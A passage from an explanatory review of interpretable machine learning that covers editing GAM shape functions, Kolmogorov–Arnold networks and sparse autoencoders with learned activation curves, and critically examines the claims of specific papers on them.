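A small average loss of performance can also hide who is affected. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) found that similar rules pulled the predictions for Lending Club borrowers towards the average. The predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid. They conclude that the rules should not, in principle, reduce access to credit, but a lender would find it harder to recognise the riskiest borrowers.

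### The danger of editing towards belief

An expert who edits a model to match what they already believe may erase something true. If an expert had forced the creatinine curve to keep rising, the drop in risk at very high levels would have disappeared. That drop led Lengerich and colleagues to suggest that doctors might start treatment too late. A hospital can avoid this loss by keeping the original model to study its care and using the edited one for decisions.

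An edit can also add prejudice. A loan officer who distrusts renters could raise the model's term for them by 0.3, which would increase their predicted odds of default by 35%. Overall accuracy might hardly change, and the new term would look as plausible as the old one. A data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Wang and colleagues reply that their program makes edits visible and reversible. It saves every version of the model with a timestamp and a message explaining the change, and it requires users to confirm all their edits before saving the final model. Wang and colleagues concede that none of this prevents somebody from adding bias or manipulating predictions.

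Analysts who don't edit a model's curves openly often change them in less visible ways. Several of the data scientists already removed inputs or retrained with different settings until the curves looked right. One considered this more objective than editing by hand, but the analyst's beliefs still determine which model is kept, and there may be no record of the discarded ones. A log of edits is better because an auditor can question each edit, but it helps only if the auditor reads it and knows enough to recognise a bad reason.

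### Evidence that an edit helped people

The right test of an edited model depends on why the original curve was wrong. If the curve reflected an outdated measurement, as with the clotting times in Münster, the edited model should predict better on patients measured the new way. If it stood in for missing information about soil, the edited model should predict better in other earthquakes. In both cases, accuracy is a fair test if the data come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

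Accuracy is a misleading test when the curve reflects past treatment, as with condition A. Testing on new records from the same hospital would not help as long as its care stayed the same.

To find out whether such an edit saves lives, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes when doctors use each version. They could first run both models without showing anyone the results, to identify the patients whose recommendations differ. If there was doubt about which version was better, they could then randomly assign hospitals to one or the other and compare deaths among the patients with differing recommendations. They would also have to count the harm to anyone who lost a place in intensive care because of the edit.

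Such a trial could be very large. The edit for the oldest pneumonia patients affected 28 people in 5,000, or 0.56%. If it reduced deaths among them from 30% to 20%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 290 affected people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many would mean recruiting from roughly 100,000 pneumonia patients. Randomising whole hospitals would usually require even more.

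Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they need to measure how an edited model performs in its intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time. Monitoring could reveal missed cases and false alarms, but without a comparison group it could not show how the same children would have fared under the unedited model.

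## Spline-based networks: exact curves inside a composed function

In a GAM, each input's contribution is added directly to the score. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) also adds up one-input curves, but it passes the sums through further curves before making a prediction. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced these networks as more accurate and easier to interpret than ordinary neural networks, at least on small scientific problems. More recently, *SW-KAN* (2026) described such models as "interpretable in a mathematically meaningful sense" because people can inspect the learned curves directly.

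KAN plots are as faithful as GAM plots, since both show functions that the model uses. But a single KAN curve rarely shows how an input affects the prediction.

### How a KAN computes a prediction

At each node, an ordinary neural network multiplies the incoming values by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a KAN, every connection has its own learned curve, called an edge function, and the nodes only add. If one layer holds the values x₁ to xₙ, node j in the next layer holds

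φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ).

This is the formula for a GAM without its intercept. A second layer of curves then takes these sums as its inputs:

f(x) = Σⱼ Φⱼ(Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)).

*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) uses this two-layer form to explain KANs in a financial setting. Liu and colleagues describe a network by the number of nodes in each layer, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes, one output and 15 curves.

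Each edge function is a fixed smooth function plus a spline:

φ(x) = w₁ × x/(1+e^(−x)) + w₂ × (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …).

The B's are B-splines, small humps that each cover a few neighbouring intervals of a grid, and training sets the coefficients c. With the usual cubic pieces, a grid of G intervals has G+3 humps. A finer grid allows a more detailed curve, and the software can transfer an existing curve to a finer grid without training the network from scratch. According to *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), training also periodically moves the grid to cover the range of values that reach each edge. For a hidden node, that range also results from training. Unlike a GAM curve, whose horizontal axis might be age in years, a curve deep inside a KAN has no such unit on its axis.

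A KAN with a single layer of curves and one output is a GAM. A KAN of shape [n, 1, 1] adds up one curve per input and passes the total through a final curve. If that final curve always rises, the model is a GAM with a learned link function. Interpretation becomes difficult once a hidden layer has two or more nodes.

### What the theorem promises

KANs are named after a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Under the theorem, any continuous function of n inputs, each within a bounded range, has an exact two-layer representation with 2n+1 hidden nodes. For the pneumonia model's 46 inputs, that would mean 93 hidden nodes, 4,278 inner curves and 93 outer curves.

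The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist, but not that they are smooth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the curves can be "non-smooth and even fractal", so they may stay jagged at any magnification. A spline with a few pieces can't reproduce such a curve, and no reader could make sense of it. Many researchers had therefore dismissed the theorem as useless for machine learning.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic because functions in science and daily life are often smooth and built from simple parts. They allow any number of nodes and layers, since extra layers can sometimes replace jagged curves with smooth ones. For example, exp(sin(x₁²+x₂²) + sin(x₃²+x₄²)) has a smooth three-layer form but may have no smooth two-layer form. They know of no version of the original theorem that covers deeper networks. They prove that, with cubic splines, the error shrinks at least as fast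 as 1/G⁴ as the number of grid intervals, G, grows. But the proof assumes that a smooth representation exists, and nobody knows whether one exists for the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic—KAN* that the theorem proves a set of curves exists but doesn't prescribe a unique one either.

### Multiplying two numbers

Suppose the correct output is the product of two inputs, x and y. In *KAN 2.0* (2024), a KAN trained on this task used two hidden nodes and the identity

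xy = ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4.

One node computes x+y and the other x−y. The edges into the nodes are straight lines, and the edges out of them are parabolas. Each plot is easy to read, yet *KAN 2.0* says it is "far from obvious" what the network is doing.

| x | y | First node: x+y | Second node: x−y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 6.25 − 0.25 = 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 5 | 0.25 − 6.25 = −6 |
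| 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 − 9 = −9 |

Raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output by 3 when y is 3 and lowers it by 3 when y is −3. Both edges from x are rising lines, so neither shows this reversal. In a GAM, a reader can look at the curve for x and see what the model does when x goes up. In this KAN, no single edge shows that, because the effect depends on y and on how all six edges combine.

A plain GAM couldn't represent the product, so the KAN is more accurate here. But a GAM with an interaction term could show the whole function in one heat map, where the reversal would be easy to see. *KAN 2.0* makes the KAN readable by adding nodes that multiply their inputs. With one such node, the network learned straight lines on every edge and multiplied x by y. This works well if the true function contains a product, but real data may contain interactions that are not products.

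The curves also aren't the only ones that fit. The KAN that Liu and colleagues trained on the same task for the first paper used 2xy = (x+y)² − (x²+y²), in which x also passes through a parabola of its own. For positive numbers, exp(log x + log y) works too, with logarithms on the edges from x and y. This is worse than the duplicated blood test, where the two GAMs gave different predictions once the two columns differed, so new data could in principle decide between them. These KANs agree on every pair of positive numbers, so no data from that range could show which curves are right.

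Even the direction of an inner curve can be arbitrary. Doubling both curves that lead into a node doesn't change the output if the next curve halves its input first, since (x+y)²/4 equals (2x+2y)²/16. A constant added before a node can likewise be subtracted after it. Reversing the sign of both curves can also leave the output unchanged, since (−x−y)²/4 equals (x+y)²/4, but the line for x now falls. In the constructed hospital example, a KAN could therefore lower the risk score of patients with condition A by using an inner curve that rises with A and an outer curve that falls. A reviewer who looked only at the inner curve would conclude that A raises the risk score.

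A convention could remove some of this ambiguity, as centring does for GAMs. For instance, it could require every hidden node to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and include a rule for the node's sign. But no such convention would determine which of the different identities for xy to use.

Repairs are harder for the same reason. Suppose an analyst wants to weaken the influence of x and deletes its edge to the second node. The network then computes (x²+2xy)/4. For x = 2 and y = 3 it gives 4 instead of 6, which may be what the analyst wanted. But for x = 2 and y = 0 it gives 1 instead of the correct product, 0, because the deleted edge had been cancelling part of another curve.

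The prediction is still guaranteed to rise with an input if every curve on every path from that input to the output rises. A lender could use this rule to ensure that a longer payment delay never lowers the predicted risk. The rule is stricter than necessary, because two falling curves in a row also make a rising function.

### The case for KANs

Liu and colleagues don't expect people to read a large KAN as it comes out of training. They first make it smaller. During training, they penalise the average size of each curve's output and add a term that favours a few large curves over many small ones. They then remove every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01. Finally, they try to replace each remaining curve f̂ with a formula,

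f̂(x) ≈ c × f(ax + b) + d,

where f comes from a list of familiar functions such as sines, exponentials and logarithms. The user can accept a suggestion, fix the formula and retrain the constants.

On data generated from exp(sin(πx) + y²), this procedure recovered the original formula to the decimals shown. It reduced a [2, 5, 1] network to a [2, 1, 1] network whose three curves were a sine, a parabola and an exponential. However, the target suited the method, since the data had no noise and every function in the formula was on the list. The formula was also additive apart from the final exponential, so a GAM with a logarithmic link would have had an equally readable solution.

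The best-known application is to knot theory, where mathematicians describe knots by numerical properties that stay the same as the knot deforms. A team at Google DeepMind had used a neural network with about 300,000 parameters to predict one of these properties, the signature, from 17 others with 78.0% accuracy. Liu and colleagues reached 81.6% with a KAN of about 200 parameters. They identified the three most important inputs from the plots, but disagreed with DeepMind about which of the three mattered most. Tests on single inputs supported their choice, which alone gave 65.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for DeepMind's.

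This is good evidence that a small KAN can help researchers explore data. But the network had the shape [17, 1, 14], with a single hidden node, so it was close to an additive model. The small size also wasn't unique to KANs. Liu and colleagues report that another group later reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters.

The knot formulas were about equally accurate but differed greatly in readability. Mathematicians had proposed λμᵣ/(μᵣ²+μᵢ²), where λ, μᵣ and μᵢ are the three important inputs, and this formula was right for 83.1% of knots. A formula extracted from a KAN by the software was right for 84.0% and agreed almost perfectly with the mathematicians' formula, but it nested sines, tangents and exponentials inside other exponentials. The researchers got something similar to the known formula, with an accuracy of 82.8%, only when they assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials.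 They also trained 200 KANs to look for any relations among the knot properties. These networks rediscovered three known relations but, as Liu and colleagues say, found nothing new.

In a physics example, a KAN was used to find the boundary between conditions in which electrons spread through a material and conditions in which they stay trapped. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The KAN's formula classified 99.0% of cases correctly but had seven terms. Dividing it by 21.06, the coefficient of αE, gives roughly αE + 2.14λ − 2.59, plus four small terms. A physicist who expected a simple law might guess the right one from this. The user in the paper is a hypothetical student, so the example doesn't show how often real users would guess correctly.

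*KAN 2.0* adds more tools for this kind of work, including a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN. It also corrects a misleading feature of the earlier plots, which drew a curve more boldly if its output was large. A large output has no effect on the result if the curves after it are flat. For (x₁²+x₂²)² + (x₃²+x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the old measure made x₃ and x₄ look more important. The new measure works backwards from the output and rated all four equally. A GAM doesn't need this correction because nothing comes between its curves and the score.

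Different random starts can produce different KANs, which *KAN 2.0* describes as either "a feature or a bug". In a search for quantities that stay constant in an oscillating system, three starts produced three different quantities, all correct. In a model of relativistic mass, one start produced the simplest solution and another produced a solution that used an extra input. To choose between them, the researchers deleted each of two edges in turn and retrained. The typical error was 0.00065 without one edge and 0.000002 without the other, which showed clearly which edge to keep. Deaths and loan defaults are far noisier than a physics formula, and a difference that small would be undetectable in hospital records.

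Pruning depends on averages, which creates a risk in medicine that isn't present in these examples. Suppose a hidden node raises the log-odds of death by 3 for the 0.3% of patients who have a rare condition and does nothing for anybody else. The average size of its outgoing curve is 0.009, so the default rule would remove the node, even though it multiplies those patients' odds of death by 20.

### Networks that choose their own formulas

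Several recent papers accept that plain KANs become hard to read as they grow. Faroughi and colleagues write that a deep KAN, written out in full, can be as opaque as an ordinary network. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, also say that larger KANs become hard to interpret, and they propose a way to shrink the network during training.

Their method starts with more curves than it needs and gives each one a gate that training can close. The training objective adds a penalty of log(n)/n for every curve or node that stays open, where n is the number of cases. They found that closing gates was not enough by itself, but when training could also choose the number of layers, the networks were much smaller and at least competitive in accuracy. The penalty per curve falls from about 0.007 for 1,000 cases to 0.0001 for 100,000, so a hospital with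 more records may well end up with a larger network to review.

In Faroughi and colleagues' version, each unit applies a function from a fixed list, such as x², sin x or eˣ, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. At first the unit blends several functions, but training gradually shifts the weight to one and the others drop out. The finished network is a formula, so the original procedure's step of fitting a formula to each curve is unnecessary. That step was a weakness because a bank that ran the splines but showed its reviewers the fitted formulas would be showing them an approximation, which is what Rudin objects to in explanations of black boxes.

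An exact formula can still have the wrong structure. When the target was x², the method selected x in the first layer and x² in the second, with a relative error of about 0.001%. The second target was sin(3x)/(1+x²) + 0.4cos(5x). The network's error was below 1%, and its six surviving units included a sine, a cosine and 1/(1+x²), which Faroughi and colleagues take as a sign that it captured the main components. But the units sat in three layers, with a sine and a square feeding into two more sines, a composition that does not appear in the target. A reader who took the network's structure as a description of the underlying process would be mistaken.

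### Nearly 900,000 curves in a small language model

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) tested whether the curves remain useful in a much larger network. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Alves and Vicente replaced the feed-forward layers of a six-layer model with KAN layers. They trained the resulting model, which had about 10 million parameters, on 57,000 short exchanges written in the personality of a fish. Each KAN layer connected 384 inputs to 384 outputs, for a total of 884,736 curves across the six layers.

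They reconstructed all of the curves, which an ordinary network does not have. By their measures, 87.8% of the curves were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. They then took the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in all, and tried to fit each with one of six simple formulas, such as a cubic or an S-shaped curve, counting a fit as successful if it explained more than 99% of the curve's variation. They also measured how much of the variation among all the curves could be explained by four basic shapes.

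| Grid intervals | Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | Most active curves that fit a simple formula | Variation explained by four shapes, trained | Variation explained by four shapes, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% | 75% | 65% |

With the smallest grid, which has two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six functions (five B-splines and the fixed one), so four shapes explain nearly everything even before training. Alves and Vicente therefore attribute this simplicity to the grid and not to anything the model learned. The formula fits do partly reflect training, since a simple formula fitted 97% of the most active curves in the trained network but only about 63% in an untrained one. With five intervals, however, the share in the trained network dropped to 18.7%.

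The smallest grid also had the lowest loss, which is a fair reason not to use a finer one in this model. But that doesn't make the curves meaningful. Almost any smooth curve resembles a cubic over a short range, and knowing that a curve is cubic doesn't reveal what the model uses it for. Alves and Vicente make the same distinction and don't treat their fits as laws.

The curves did help with pruning. Alves and Vicente ranked all of them by activity and removed the weakest. Removing 20–25% raised the loss by less than 0.005, while removing even 10% at random did more damage than removing the weakest 30%. They then pruned an ordinary network by removing the hidden units that were least active on real text, and it coped almost as well:

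| Share removed | Increase in loss, KAN | Increase in loss, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The KAN ranking has the advantage of needing only the curves, not text. But the ordinary network started from a lower loss (0.277 compared with 0.288), so it was still the better model after both had lost 30%.

On standard tests, Alves and Vicente found no consistent benefit from KANs. They trained two ordinary designs and two KAN variants, ten times each, on about 10 million words of text, much of it speech to children. All four designs picked the grammatical sentence in 62.4% to 63.1% of 59,875 pairs and performed at chance on a test of world knowledge.

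This comparison makes the kind of KAN that people can inspect look better than it is. Both variants share functions within groups of units, which makes them faster. The B-spline KAN, which has a separate curve on every connection, scored about 59% on a smaller version of the grammar test, compared with about 63% for the four main designs. It also took twice as long as the ordinary network to generate text in the fish model. Two larger KAN variants, with about 125 million and 286 million parameters, also did worse than ordinary networks after the same number of training steps.

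Nobody could review the full set of curves by hand. At three minutes per curve, close to the Münster team's pace, it would take about 44,000 hours, or 22 years of full-time work. Pruning a quarter of the curves first would still leave 33,000 hours. The Münster reviewers knew what each input was, but a curve that links one hidden unit to another has no named quantity on either axis, so a reviewer could read every height without knowing whether the curve was harmful. The attention layers, where the model combines words, have no curves to review.

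### Checking a KAN for patients or borrowers

The experiments with knots, physics formulas and text don't test the safety claim that people make for GAMs, because none of them involved a doctor or a loan officer trying to find a harmful pattern in a KAN.

For a pattern like the one with asthma, a reviewer of a KAN with several hidden nodes would do better to ignore the curves at first. The reviewer could switch asthma on and off in a sample of patient records and compare the two predictions for each patient. This would show asthma's exact effect on each patient's predicted risk, including any reversals that depend on other inputs. But the method works on any black box that accepts altered records, so the researchers of the 1990s could have used it on their neural network. It also requires the reviewer to suspect asthma or test every input in turn.

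The curves might then help locate the part of the network responsible, although the analyst would still have to check how changing one curve affects everyone else's predictions. For finding unexpected patterns in plots, the safest choice is a KAN with one hidden node and a final curve that only rises. Its inner curves have the same meaning as a GAM's shape functions, apart from their scale, and the same weaknesses, including sensitivity to overlapping inputs and to past treatment.

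## Sparse autoencoders with learned activation curves

The curves of a GAM or a KAN are part of the model that makes the predictions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to describe the inside of an existing one. Some recent SAEs have learned curves that can be plotted exactly, but the plots show what the SAE computes, and the SAE only approximates the network under study.

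### From activations to latents

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called activations. A single activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of values across the whole list, and these patterns overlap.

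An SAE tries to recover these patterns from a large sample of activations. It has a dictionary of units called latents, usually more of them than there are numbers in the list, and it rebuilds each list from the few latents that are active. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe the calculation in two steps. For a list of activations x, the encoder works out how active each latent is:

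zⱼ = φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Here wⱼ·x is a weighted sum of the activations, bⱼ is a constant called the bias, and φ is the activation function. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dⱼ in proportion to their activity:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first part measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents towards zero, and λ sets its strength.

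Most SAEs use one of three activation functions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. TopK keeps the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

### An additive model over learned directions

If each latent has its own learned curve φⱼ, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + Σ dⱼ φⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

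For any single number in x̂, this is the formula of a GAM without a link function. Unlike a GAM's inputs, which are given, the inputs here are weighted sums learned in training. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have the same form, with curves of a fixed shape. TopK SAEs do not, because a latent's activity also depends on the other latents' weighted sums. A weighted sum of 5 might be kept unchanged for one SAE input and set to zero for another, so no curve can map the weighted sum to the latent's activity.

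The curves exactly describe the SAE's reconstruction x̂, but x̂ differs from the model's original activations x. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, an early language model, replacing one layer's activations with the output of a widely used ReLU SAE raises the prediction loss by 0.142. This multiplies the model's perplexity, roughly the number of next words its prediction is spread across, by about 1.15. Rudin's objection to separate explanations of black boxes therefore applies to SAEs, even when their curves are easy to read.

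The plots also lack labels, because the horizontal axis of a latent's curve is a weighted sum of hundreds of activations. To name a latent, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and guess what they have in common, or ask a language model to guess. The vertical axis shows how much of the direction dⱼ the SAE adds. As with the inner curves of a KAN, the effect on the network's output depends on the later layers.

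An additive SAE also leaves out anything that depends on combinations of latents. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, extended an SAE for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B with terms that combine latents, and the reconstruction error fell by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Most of the improvement came from a second set of purely linear terms, so it is weaker evidence for interactions than it first appears. In an earlier version of the experiment, which trained the extra terms after the SAE, the linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations by itself.

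Budd and colleagues point out that ordinary SAEs are already splines. As long as the same latents stay active, x̂ is a linear function of x plus a constant, and this function changes when a latent switches on or off. Learned cubic curves replace these linear pieces with curved ones.

Budd and colleagues also prove that making a dictionary readable reduces its accuracy. The most accurate model made of linear pieces would sort the activations into clusters and use separate directions within each one. The first latent in one cluster would then be unrelated to the first latent in the next, so no latent would have the same interpretation across clusters. An SAE avoids this by sharing one dictionary across all inputs. In a small test on 100 points in three clusters, the SAE had a lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's average, but a higher error than the model with separate directions.

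### Nearly a thousand curves in a weather model

The clearest example of an SAE with one learned curve per latent comes from weather forecasting. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studies SONNY, a forecasting model with 20.5 million parameters. SONNY divides the globe into 7,200 patches and, at the layer Cheon examined, has a vector of 384 activations for each patch. Cheon trained the SAE, called KAN-SAE, on 3.6 million of these vectors from 500 days in 2016 and 2017. KAN-SAE has 1,024 latents, and each latent's curve is a cubic spline with nine coefficients. For comparison, Cheon trained an otherwise identical SAE with ReLU.

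| | KAN-SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents, out of 1,024 | 975 | 566 |
| Explained variance | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Average total activity (sum of the absolute values of z) | 111.4 | 147.4 |
| Pairs of latents with a correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Days on which the median latent was active, out of 53 | 51 | 1 |

KAN-SAE has 72% more "live" latents (those the SAE uses) than the ReLU version, and they overlap less. However, it reconstructs the activations slightly less accurately, leaving 15.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13.4% for the ReLU version.

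Without using climate labels, Cheon looked for latents whose activity was concentrated in one region. Latent 590 was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Its peak was 2° from the centre of the event, while the closest match in the ReLU SAE was 51° away, over the Middle East. The curve of latent 590 stays near zero in ordinary weather and rises steeply in the conditions that produce heatwaves. Another latent followed Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018, but the two SAEs did equally well on that event, each with a latent within 3° of the storm.

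To test whether the heatwave latent matters to the forecast, Cheon added its direction to SONNY's activations on five days of the heatwave:

x_new = x + α × d₅₉₀.

At α = 2, the 24-hour forecast for Europe became 1.42°C warmer on average, with increases of more than 3°C in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The forecast for the rest of the world hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that SONNY uses something close to this direction to forecast European temperatures.

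### What the weather comparison leaves open

Cheon concludes that nonlinear activation functions are "essential" for interpreting weather models of this kind. The comparison doesn't support that strong a claim, partly because it counts live latents by two different rules. A ReLU latent usually counts as live if it is ever active. A KAN-SAE latent counts as live if its largest spline coefficient is at least 1.4021 in absolute value, a cut-off Cheon chose because the coefficients fell into two groups. This rule doesn't use the latent's activations on data. B-spline basis functions add up to 1, so a latent whose nine coefficients all equal 2 has a flat curve at height 2 and would count as live even though its output never changes. The penalty makes such an extreme case unlikely, but the counts of 975 and 566 still aren't directly comparable.

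It is also unclear which SAE is sparser. Total activity doesn't determine how many latents are active, since one latent at 100 and a thousand latents at 0.1 have the same total. KAN-SAE's lower total therefore doesn't establish Cheon's inference that it represents the same information with fewer active latents. ReLU sets a latent to zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, but nothing in Cheon's formula sets a spline's output to zero. As in a GAM, raising a curve by a constant and lowering b to match leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so only the penalty treats zero differently from other values.

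KAN-SAE may be the less sparse of the two, since its median latent was active on 51 of 53 days. But each day has 7,200 patches, so a latent could be active every day and still be inactive on almost all patches. The number of active latents per patch would show which model is sparser, but Cheon doesn't report it. If many latents are active at once, there is less reason to expect each to have a single meaning.

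Each latent in a ReLU SAE has a bias that sets a threshold, although Cheon says that a fixed ReLU cannot express the heatwave latent's threshold. With a bias of −3, a weighted sum of 2 gives max(0, 2 − 3) = 0 and a weighted sum of 4 gives 1. The spline adds a rise that gets steeper, but Cheon did not test whether this made the heatwave latent possible. KAN-SAE also had more chances to find a good match to the heatwave, with 975 candidates against 566 for the ReLU SAE. As Cheon notes, MacMillan and Ouellette had already used an SAE without learned curves to find latents for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and sea ice in another weather model, GraphCast.

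The steering test doesn't involve the latent's curve, because the formula contains d₅₉₀ but not φ₅₉₀. The warming would have been the same if the curve had been a straight line. The forecast's nearly linear response to α isn't evidence about the curve either. Testing the curve would require changing its shape, for example by flattening the steep part, and checking whether the forecast changes as the plot suggests.

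Cheon used maps and dates, not the curves, to identify the heatwave latent, and plotted its curve afterwards. Cheon acknowledges that the study covers one layer of one model and two kinds of weather, and that the rule for live latents needs a firmer basis.

### One learned curve for a whole language model SAE

Yin and colleagues use learned curves differently in their Rational SAE, which they tested on three language models. All of its latents share one curve, a ratio of two polynomials cut off at zero, with 18 coefficients and two scaling constants. An SAE with 65,536 latents therefore has only one curve to plot, which can't show how the latents differ.

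The experiments are better controlled than Cheon's. Yin and colleagues started from published SAEs, swapped in the learned curve, and retrained each one while keeping the average number of active latents almost the same. They also retrained control versions in which the curve stayed fixed, to separate the effect of the curve from the effect of extra training. These are the errors for the language model Pythia-160m, multiplied by 100:

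| Original SAE | Before retraining | Retrained, fixed curve | Retrained, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The learned curve accounts for 93% of the improvement on the ReLU SAE. The penalty on total activity makes a ReLU SAE's active latents too weak, and the learned curve corrects this with a smooth jump just above zero. JumpReLU already has a jump, which probably explains why a learned curve adds so little there. Replacing TopK with a shared curve that has a fixed cut-off has the side benefit of making the SAE an additive model again.

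Yin and Yu's earlier abstract for *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, in the ICML 2026 listings, says that the method "strictly improves" on the original SAEs. The later version is more careful, reporting that the learned curve lowered the error of 47 of 51 SAEs for Pythia-160m, left three unchanged and made one slightly worse. Yin and colleagues also say that they did not study how the curve affects interpretability, beyond checking that simple classifiers trained on the latents stayed about as accurate (93.71% compared with 93.69%). Their result is good evidence that a learned curve can make an SAE approximate the network more closely.

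Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, put the curves in the language model itself by replacing its feed-forward layers with KAN layers made of polynomials. They then trained an SAE on the activations and traced its latents back to particular polynomials. On a collection of simple stories, the model's loss was 2.89, nearly the same as that of a GPT-2 model with more parameters. They identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment and propose editing them to change the model's output. The polynomials are exactly what the model computes, but the SAE used to find them is still an approximation. A reader who starts from a poorly named latent would misinterpret the polynomials traced from it, even though their formulas are exact.

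### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a seed. If another seed gives different latents that reconstruct the activations equally well, a named latent may reflect the training run more than the network. Equally accurate GAMs with different curves pose the same problem, but with SAEs the inputs to the curves differ too. Researchers who check for this in language models usually count two latents as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

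Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and ranked the latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five of the models, including GPT-2, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation in a layer lie along one direction. Suppose this direction is the first of three coordinates and the SAE must reconstruct (8, 0, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and another (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Either run reconstructs (8, 0, 0) exactly when both of its latents are at 5. But the cosine between any latent from one run and any from the other is only 0.64, so none of them match.

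Such latents look important largely because they cancel one another's errors, like the two curves in the cancelling model of the duplicated blood test. In the example, deleting the first latent of the first run leaves (4, −3, 0), where the −3 is an error in a coordinate that should be zero. Delisle and Tan found that in four of the models, removing only the sideways part of the top latents did 88–100% of the damage of removing them entirely.

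The same dominant direction inflates explained variance. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Since the direction holds about 99.9% of the total variance, an SAE that reconstructs it well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

One remedy is to penalise total activity, which favours a single latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) because it would need an activity of only 8, compared with a total of 10 for either pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recur rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68%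 of latents recurred. KAN-SAE penalises total activity, which should help, but Cheon doesn't report whether a second run would find the heatwave latent again.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

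Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency, over all latents, for important ones to recur. Their finding that the most important latents are the least stable seems to contradict this, but it concerns only the very top of the ranking. Stability is therefore reassuring about an average latent in GPT-2, but not about the few a reviewer would probably look at first.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs cover roughly the same part of the activation space but divide it differently, much as a GAM can split an effect among correlated inputs in different ways. They pooled latents from many runs, kept those that recurred, and used them to build SAEs with more stable latents and nearly the same explained variance. Pooling is a sensible precaution, although runs that share a training method could also share the errors it produces.

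*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drew attention to the problem by reporting that only 30% of latents recurred across training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model actually uses.

### Latents from random directions and random networks

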